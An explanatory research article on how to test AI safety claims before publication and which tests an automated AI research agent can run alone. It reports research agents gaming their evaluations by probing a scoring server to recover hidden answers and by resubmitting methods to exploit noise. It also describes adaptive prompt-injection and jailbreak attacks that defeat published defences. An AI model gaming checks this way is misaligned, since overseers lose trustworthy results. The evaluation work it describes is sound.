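# Tests that could refute an AI safety result before publication, and which of them an automated researcher can run alone

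## What a safety result claims and what would refute it

An AI safety result is a published claim that a model, a defence or a training method has a safety property, such as resisting attack or lacking certain knowledge. A company might report that its language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts) refuses requests for help with weapons. A university group might report that a filter stops instructions hidden in a web page from taking over an AI assistant. Other groups report that they have removed a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses through unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability.

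A refutation test is an experiment whose outcome could show that a safety result is false. Authors have good reason to run such tests on their own work before publishing it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers and similar systems, reports that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

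The author of a safety result may now be an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little or no human direction. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AARs from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. These agents read the literature, devised training methods and used them to make small language models less deceptive, less sycophantic and harder to trick. A report that such a method works is a safety result, and an AAR could in principle also try to refute it.

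### Claims of absence

Most safety results are negative claims: no attack works, no trace of the knowledge remains, or no bad behaviour appears in situations the researchers did not examine. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples for the most capable models. In one, an external red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found no increase above a set threshold in the help a model gives with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In another, the model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set. That figure is complete as a count over those prompts, but authors often use such figures to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues then class the claim as normative instead of descriptive. It is now also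 a negative claim, because it covers prompts nobody has tried.

One working attack refutes the claim that no attack works, but a thousand failed attacks do not prove it, because the next one may succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry in computer security. People can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since security concerns the future and years without a break-in are compatible with a break-in tomorrow. Herley also distinguishes the claim that a measure is sufficient for security from the claim that it is necessary. A single breach can refute a claim of sufficiency, such as "this defence is enough". No observation can refute a claim of necessity, because that would take a system known to be secure without the measure.

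Even a mathematically proven security claim can be refuted by an attack the proof didn't cover. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its makers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code and proved that secret information could not leak. Spectre, an attack that appeared four years later, infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program. The proof had not covered timing. Böhme concludes that security claims improve when researchers find evidence against them, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and look again.

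AI safety results seldom rest on even a partial proof. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for the claim that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument rests almost entirely on behavioural tests and gives no reason to think such tests could suffice for so serious a claim. The objection doesn't settle whether the models could scheme, but it means that a reader has to know how thoroughly Google DeepMind tested for those abilities.

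### Threat models, attacks and access

The claim "no attack works" is too broad to test. Someone who can rewrite a model's internals at will can make it do anything, and if researchers may rule out any attack after seeing it, nothing can refute their claim. They therefore need a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources under which the safety result is claimed to hold. For an AI assistant that reads web pages, the threat model might say that the attacker wants the assistant to send an email the user did not ask for, knows how the defence works, can write text on one page, and gets 10,000 tries. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence without a threat model is usually either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. They also hold that an attack must stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes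 to an image up to a certain size, a successful attack with a larger change may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute their claim.

Authors can say beforehand which results would change their minds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires model reports to state what evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion. For full credit, a report must also state whether the developers registered their interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

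Every threat model includes the attacker's level of access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, as a chatbot customer does. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse isn't always true. In either case, Carlini and colleagues advise authors to assume that the attacker knows the defence's design.

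A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks gathered before the defence was built. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it targets. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack produces the behaviour the defence was meant to prevent. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes 50 attempts on each of 100 test cases and succeeds once on each, the rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by cases.

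*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much static and adaptive results can differ. The paper tests two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not forget it. Against the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, the attack success rate was as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence raised the rate above 95% for both. The low figure was accurate for the static attacks, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a measure of how well the defences resist attackers in general.

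When a safety result claims a rate, such as "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed", an attack that stays inside the threat model and succeeds 95% of the time refutes it, but one success in 10,000 attempts does not.

A failed attack may mean only that the attacker made a mistake. A positive control can check for this by running the test on a case known to be flawed, where a working test must find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a deliberately broken model and confirming that the attack succeeds against it. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence is not evidence that the defence works.

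### Why random sampling is not enough

The simplest refutation test is to feed a system many random inputs and wait for something to go wrong. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails once in a billion inputs. The chance that a million random trials include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or just under 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the tester sees a perfect record, exactly as for a system that never fails. A 95% chance of catching the flaw would take about three billion trials.

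According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even a million trials would almost certainly miss a flaw that occurs once in a billion queries, yet at a billion queries a day that flaw would appear about once a day.

Jones and colleagues partly solve this problem by estimating the probability that a query will produce a bad answer, rather than recording whether it did. This probability is often small but not zero. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so a small test can forecast the risk in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that users' queries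 come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the simulated adversaries in the misuse experiments did not adapt to the model.

An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption, because they don't draw inputs at random and can reuse any input that works. What matters then is the worst outcome that any permitted input can produce. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of an average but very little information about this maximum, so a refutation test has to search for failures, using what it learns from each failed attempt to choose the next. A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of safety the more often it would have succeeded against an unsafe model than a safe one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate this.

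### When an automated researcher can run a test alone

Searching takes labour, and AARs supply it cheaply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran nine of them for 800 hours in total at about $22 an hour, on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Whether an AAR can be left alone to test its own safety result is a separate matter. It can if the test meets four conditions, which serve as the yardstick for every test covered below:

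1. **Specification:** someone can set out the procedure in advance.
2. **Scoring:** a machine can score the outcome.
3. **Separation:** the runner cannot influence the scoring.
4. **Reach:** the flaw lies within the space the runner would search.

Specifying a test in advance keeps whoever runs it from redefining success after seeing the results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each AAR had to write up its method before training, and the system froze the text before any result came in. A fixed benchmark is easy to specify in advance, but an adaptive attack can only be partly specified, because the instruction "find a way round this defence" leaves out the most important step.

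For scoring, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where it is hard to specify what a good answer is. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding what the experiment implies about a model's honesty is a fuzzy one. The paper adds that seemingly crisp tasks often involve judgement calls; in automated red teaming, somebody still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring program.

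Separation is hard to achieve. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and had them submit predictions to a remote server that returned only a score. Agents recovered the correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted this or the other tricks they found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, concludes that automated research needs evaluations the agents cannot tamper with, along with human inspection of both results and methods. Chen and colleagues used a separate evaluator and had the operating system block access to the held-out data, but they still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some of those AARs had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scoring would favour it, which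 they could do without access to the held-out data.

Reach is the condition an AAR is least able to check for itself, because it would have to know what it is failing to think of. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no distinct starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues later found no correlation between how broadly their AARs explored and how well they raised their scores. This is much less reassuring for refuting a result than for improving a method, because the only attack that works may be one the agents never tried. An AAR may also overlook a flaw in the test itself. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Few human researchers would make this mistake, and the agent may not recognise it as one.

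### Independence and inventiveness

When a test fails one of these conditions, the usual remedy is to bring in an outside adversary. Outsiders can add independence, because they share neither the authors' incentives nor their assumptions, and inventiveness, because they come up with attacks nobody had listed. Independence mainly helps with separation, since a tester with no stake in whether the result passes has no reason to skew the scoring. Inventiveness matters most for reach.

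An evaluator can have no stake in a result and still devise no tests of its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes and found an arrangement they call "execution without design", in which a body runs tests that others designed. Such a body can score honestly, but it checks only what the designers chose to test. Adan and colleagues would not call it fully independent, because their definition also requires evaluators to exercise their own judgement over methods. Here it is more useful to define independence narrowly, as having no stake in the result, because that keeps it separate from the ability to devise new tests.

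People inventive enough to find flaws in a safety result often have a stake in the outcome. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, but these researchers are the people who most want the attacks to fail. Bringing in outsiders does not always solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. It recommends disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

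A second AI model has no financial stake or career to protect, but it may well share the first model's assumptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their abilities improve. These results may not carry over from exam questions to attacks, and neither study measured how often two AI attackers overlook the same weakness. Until someone measures this, there is little reason to count a second model as an independent adversary for an AAR merely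 because it has a different name.

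## Checking that a failed attack was a competent attack

Researchers studying image classifiers had to tell strong defences from weak attacks well before anyone was attacking chatbots. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for this, which became the model for later ones. The guide expanded on Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web page of advice published after researchers found that over half the defence papers at a leading conference had overstated their results. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several evaluations with a flaw it would have revealed. They warn readers not to follow the checklist mechanically, but a script can check much of it.

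### How an attack on an image classifier works

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of pixels and gives each possible label a score. The attacker wants it to mislabel a picture after changes that a person would barely notice. The threat model sets a perturbation budget, for example that no pixel may move by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A gradient attack then goes as follows:

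1. The attacker chooses a loss function, a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to the desired mistake.
2. The attacker uses the gradient to work out how to nudge each pixel to lower the loss.
3. The attacker nudges all the pixels that way and pulls back any that have gone over budget.
4. The attacker repeats this, often hundreds of times, until the label changes or the steps run out.

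A gradient-free attack makes small trial changes and uses their effect on the scores to estimate a useful direction. An attack with random noise makes each try without using the results of earlier ones.

### The items a script can check

Most of the mechanical checks compare a stronger attack with a weaker one. If an attack with more time, freedom or information succeeds less often than one with less, the stronger attack was run badly.

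An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. The success rate should also rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. With no limit on the budget, the attack should succeed every time, since it could replace the picture with a picture of something else. Even if each pixel may change by only half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. If a defence still scores well at that point, the attack is broken.

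Doubling the number of steps in an attack should not change its success rate. If the rate rises, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on two standard image datasets usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million.

Gradient-free attacks should do worse than gradient attacks. Random noise should do worst, even with the 10,000 or more tries per picture that the checklist recommends. This ranking should hold for individual pictures as well as on average.

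The remaining mechanical check is to remove the defence and attack again. Authors often make other changes to a model when they add a defence, and one of these may be stopping the attack. Under the checklist, they remove only the protective parts. If the attack still fails, something not intended as protection is stopping it. For a defence that relies on randomness, they can fix the random choice at one value and confirm that the attack now works.

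### Gradient masking

Several of these checks detect gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the scores don't move and the gradient is zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, so it stays at its starting point and fails. A slightly larger change, still within the budget, would push the pixel to the next level and alter the classifier's input. The misclassified inputs are as close to the original image as they were before the defence was added, and an attacker can find them by making these larger changes and watching the scores.

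*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced gradient masking to three causes. Some defences contain operations with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. Still others run such long chains of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use. Of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models stated in the defence papers.

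Here is how an ordering check exposes the problem, with invented numbers. A team tests its defence on 1,000 pictures. The gradient attack succeeds on 100 (10%) and a gradient-free attack on 600 (60%):

| Invented example | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 80 |
| Only the gradient attack succeeds | 20 |
| Only the gradient-free attack succeeds | 520 |
| Neither succeeds | 380 |

The team had planned to report an attack success rate of 10%. But a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run the gradient-free attack, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least 60% of the time. Together, the two attacks break 620 pictures, or 62%, which refutes the 10% claim whatever made the gradient attack fail. The gradient attack missed mistakes within its budget on the 520 pictures in the third row. Masking is the likely reason, though a bug or a badly chosen step size could produce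 the same pattern. Repairing the gradient attack may show that the true figure is well above 62%.

Real cases have been at least as bad. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran gradient-free attacks on two defences that had kept classifiers at 75% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell below 10% for one and to zero for the other. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows the result expected when the gradient attack is competent. A classifier kept 61.1% accuracy under the gradient attack and 64.9% under a gradient-free one, which rarely did better on any single image.

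Gradient masking can be present even when gradient attacks outperform gradient-free ones, as they normally should. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the usual signs of masking. The defence raised accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack from 65.44% to 70.26%. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.70%, lower than with no defence. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that randomised models tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well, so noise can weaken both kinds of attack and leave their order looking normal.

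### Turning the checks into automatic alarms

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that 13 defences published after the checklist still came with overstated robustness figures. They blame this partly on how hard the advice is to apply, and they wrote six indicators that a program can compute while an attack runs. An alarm goes off when:

- the gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error;
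- the loss is erratic, differing by 10% or more on average across 100 random points very close to the picture;
- the attack found a mislabelled picture along the way but returned a later one that the classifier gets right (a bug in the four most used Python attack libraries);
- the best loss so far was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range;
- the attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one;
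- an attack with no budget fails.

The first four have fairly standard fixes, such as averaging over noise, keeping the best picture found or taking more steps. The last two usually need a new loss function or a better stand-in, and Pintor and colleagues say neither is easy to automate.

They tried the indicators on seven defences, with 100 test pictures each. They also ran two versions of an off-the-shelf attack that tunes its own step size, each with a different loss function. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

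| Defence | Original attack | Better of the two off-the-shelf attacks | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

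At least one indicator fired on every original evaluation. None fired on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended classifier and one of a classifier trained on attacked pictures, which kept 48% accuracy. Two sound cases are too few to say how often the indicators raise false alarms. The no-budget alarm also fired on all six of the more recent defences the researchers examined. They call those evaluations unreliable but did not try to break the defences, so the alarms are a reason to test again and don't refute anything. The researchers also stress that a stronger attack might still succeed when no indicator fires.

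### The items that need judgement

The success of the off-the-shelf attacks also depends heavily on the loss function. Against defensive distillation, one loss left accuracy at 99% and the other cut it to zero. Against the Turning a Weakness into a Strength detector, the loss that had failed on distillation cut accuracy to 3%, while the other left it at 68%. A script can run both and keep the lower accuracy, which was enough for four of the seven defences. For the other three, this left accuracy at 12% to 51%, while attacks that people had repaired for each defence cut it to between 0% and 9%.

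Changing the loss well requires understanding how the defence works. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds a "reject" label for suspicious pictures. The original attack sometimes got stuck because it had pushed the picture away from its correct label and into the reject label. The repaired attack avoided raising the reject score.

The threat model needs judgement too. A script can check that a paper states the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, but not whether any real attacker fits that description. Choosing attacks that really differ also takes judgement. Two well-known gradient attacks are nearly identical except that one starts from a random point, so a paper that runs both has hardly tested more than a paper that runs one. A script could measure how often two attacks break the same pictures, but that would not reveal a kind of attack missing from the set.

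### What changes with language models

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the checklist transfers only partly to language models. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel slightly, and a gradient is a poor guide to which word to change. Attackers also lack a clean loss function for "harmful reply", so they have to aim for a substitute, such as making the reply open with agreement.

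*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) measured how much this weakens attacks. It used brute force to find inputs that made a small language model, GPT-2, produce a chosen output, then ran existing text attacks on the same cases. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as much text. Against language models that also accept pictures, a standard gradient attack on the picture succeeded every time. The failure of the text attacks was therefore almost no evidence that a model was robust. Attacks have improved a great deal since, as the results of Nasr and colleagues show, but the ordering check is still unreliable for text. Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks on language models often come from people rather than gradients, so it is normal for a gradient-free attack to beat a gradient attack on text, and this is not a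 sign of masking.

There is also no natural perturbation budget. A picture of a cat has to go on looking like a cat, or the mislabelling means nothing, whereas a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt looked like. That removes the curve that must climb to 100%. The nearest replacement is the number of attempts, and researchers often fail to hold it constant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% counted a success if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the 31% came from a single reply per prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is

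1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

Random sampling isn't reliably the weakest method either. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the chat model Llama 2 7B 160 prompts with no attack, sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting, and found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study scored 88% with about 50 tries, though that study used a different scoring model.

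Other checks can still show that the attack was too weak, if doubling the attacker's effort raises the success rate or if the attack fails to break an undefended copy of the model.

### When the scorer is wrong

A program can check whether a picture's label has changed, but researchers usually have another model, called a judge, decide whether a language model's reply is harmful. Early judges were often poor. When *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several with expert labels, one classifier missed 74% of successful attacks, and a rule that searched for set phrases wrongly flagged 23% of harmless replies.

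*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models prompted to judge the replies rarely flagged harmless ones, but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that people found about 45% of the replies harmful, while the classifier would have reported 53% and the weakest chat model 3%. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their prompts, so stronger judges may well do better. Placing harmless text around a harmful reply also often changed the chat models' verdicts.

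*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found that four established judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The attack that looked strongest by the judges' count was the weakest after correction for false alarms. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some topics they were almost unanimously wrong. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. These judges would therefore do better on an ordinary mix of replies.

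Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If a judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then on average

measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

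Missed successes make a defence look stronger than it is, while false alarms make it look weaker. A judge that recognises only 17% of harmful replies and raises no false alarms would turn a true attack success rate of 17% into a reported 3%. Rando and colleagues point out a worse case, in which the defence filters replies with the same model that later judges them. The defence then gets a perfect score because it has already removed every reply the judge would count as harmful.

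Scoring an attack is much easier when success is an observable event. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counted an attack on an AI agent as successful only if the agent's log showed the intended effect. Two judges agreed with human auditors on 94% and 98% of a balanced sample, and in every disagreement the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. These errors make a defence look weaker than it is, which is safer than making it look stronger.

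### Which items an automated researcher can run alone

On an image classifier, an AAR can run nearly all the mechanical checks alone. Pintor and colleagues showed that people can fix the procedures and thresholds in advance, which meets the specification condition, and an attack can be scored by whether the label changes. Separation needs care, because an AAR that supplies both the gradient attack and the gradient-free attack could supply two weak ones that still rank in the expected order. A separate process should run the comparison attacks and confirm that each altered picture is within budget. Reach is limited to faults that somebody has already described, so an AAR can use these checks to reject a bad evaluation but not to certify a good one.

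With language models, whether an AAR can run this check alone depends mainly on how success is scored. If success means that an agent sent an email or deleted a file, the AAR can double the number of attempts, attack an undefended copy and count the results from the log. If success means a harmful reply, people first have to label a sample of replies produced by the same attacks on the same defended model, because a judge's error rates measured in other settings may not apply. The AAR must also have no way to train its defence against that judge.

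The items that need judgement fail different conditions. No machine can score whether a threat model is realistic. New loss functions can be scored automatically once they are written, so an AAR can try hundreds, and a single one that breaks the defence is enough to refute the result. If they all fail, the AAR may not have searched widely enough to find a strong attack, and the same doubt applies when it chooses its own set of attacks.

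## Attacks tailored to the defence, and how far AI agents can write them

The mechanical checks can show that an attack was badly run, but someone still has to write a better one. That usually means studying the particular defence and building an attack around its weak points. Until recently only people could do this, but an AAR testing its own defence has to do it too.

### What tailoring adds to a checklist

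In 2017 hardly any papers proposing image-classifier defences tested them with adaptive attacks. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether the newer evaluations were more reliable. They chose 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences, reported on every one, and kept to the threat model each paper claimed. They broke all 13, and most were no more robust than a baseline classifier.

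Almost all the original papers included an attack labelled adaptive, but often it was one that had broken an earlier defence, reused without changes to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues did better with well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The earlier evaluations mostly lacked a good idea of where the defence was weak.

The researchers read each paper and its source code and wrote down reasons why the defence might fail. They then designed a loss function, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. The loss function mattered most. For example, a defence might pair a classifier with a detector that rejects pictures with a high suspicion score. A tester might add the classifier's confidence in the right label to the suspicion score and search for a picture that makes the total small. The search can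 lower the total by pushing the suspicion score far below the rejection threshold while the label stays correct. The attack then fails, but it passes the convergence check from the 2019 checklist because the total falls smoothly and extra steps change nothing. More computing power would not help, because even a picture with the lowest possible total need not be a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent and found several evaluations that depended on one.

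Some other defences had many parts but relied on only one or two, so attacking those was enough. Many detectors failed when the attacker altered an image until the network's internal response to it nearly matched its response to a real image from another class. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no fixed attack program would have been enough. It does not rule out a program that reads a new defence, identifies possible weaknesses and writes a new attack, though nobody had such a program in 2020.

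### A loop that adapts to the defence

For language models, an attack can adapt a good deal without understanding anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose:** the attacker writes a batch of candidate attacks.
2. **Score:** it runs them against the defended system and measures how close each came to success.
3. **Select:** it keeps the most promising ones.
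4. **Update:** it uses them to change how it writes the next batch.

They built three automated versions. The first follows gradients, a method they still consider unreliable for text. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose attacks, updating its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The third is a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks found so far.

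The researchers turned these on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which went from as low as 1% to over 95%, were two of them. For nine others, the results were:

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
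| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist harmful requests | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to separate trusted from untrusted text | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | Search | Over 90% each |
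| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The last of the 12, Data Sentinel, checks whether text makes a model fail to repeat a secret key. The attack evaded it every time and made the model do a different task from its assigned one, with over 80% accuracy. The Meta-SecAlign result is the clearest comparison, because the static attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time on the same benchmark, AgentDojo.

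Against MELON, an attacker gained more from the defence's feedback than from knowing its design. MELON runs an AI agent normally and records which tools it uses, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes any of the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. The search reached a 76% success rate without explicit knowledge of this design, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. Once the researchers gave the attacker the paper and the code, it quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. For the prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

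People still made some important choices. They picked the attack they thought most likely to break each defence, and when the defence was a detector, they fed its confidence score back to the attacker. They also gave the attacker a lot of computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Human contestants in a parallel competition found successful attacks that the automated search had missed.

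None of the 12 defences is system-level, meaning one that limits what the software around a model lets it do. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on AI agents, includes such defences and finds them the most robust. It also separates whether a defence can fail against a well-informed attacker with ample resources from how well it holds up against a more ordinary one. A safety result could reasonably make either claim, provided that its threat model specifies the attacker.

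### Adapting or only trying more often

An attacker that adapts over many rounds also gets many tries, and it is easy to confuse the two advantages. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the agent's earlier replies and could change its approach, while the agent began each round with no memory of the previous one. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

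Repetition alone could account for much of that rise. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attacker learned nothing, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, it would be 7%. The real figures may owe more to adaptation than this suggests, because the chance of success probably varied between scenarios and repeated attempts do little where it is close to zero. The benchmark clearly shows that a single-round test gives a misleadingly low figure, but it doesn't show how much adapting contributed.

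In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model the same number of queries to a defended OpenAI model under two conditions. In one, the attempts were independent, while in the other the attacker saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The attacker with feedback broke more of the test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose, so adaptation helps beyond the benefit of extra tries.

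The researchers then trained an attacker, GPT-Red, to exploit such feedback. It was trained against a varied group of defending models while they learned to resist it. It could alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and programs rejected attacks that broke these limits. GPT-Red found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the next model, GPT-5.6, to resist attack. That is a sensible use of a strong attacker, but it makes GPT-Red a weaker test of GPT-5.6, because a model's success against an attacker it trained with is less informative than its success against a new one. Nasr and colleagues similarly warn that defenders should not treat the attacks in their paper as a target to beat.

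### Breaking defences from their source code

Tramèr and colleagues did much of their tailoring by reading code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the same. They collected 51 implementations of image-classifier defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote the same kinds of defence in code that is easier to analyse. An agent receives the code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may alter each picture, and must return altered versions. The researchers counted a defence as broken if the attack cut the defended classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

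General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that worked in four steps, following the way a human expert would proceed:

1. Get the defended classifier running on a picture.
2. Rewrite it so that it yields a gradient.
3. Try one step in the direction of the gradient, to see whether it helps.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

The first two rows below come from that March 2025 version of the paper. The last two come from the version published in July, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model and combined several agents.

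| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
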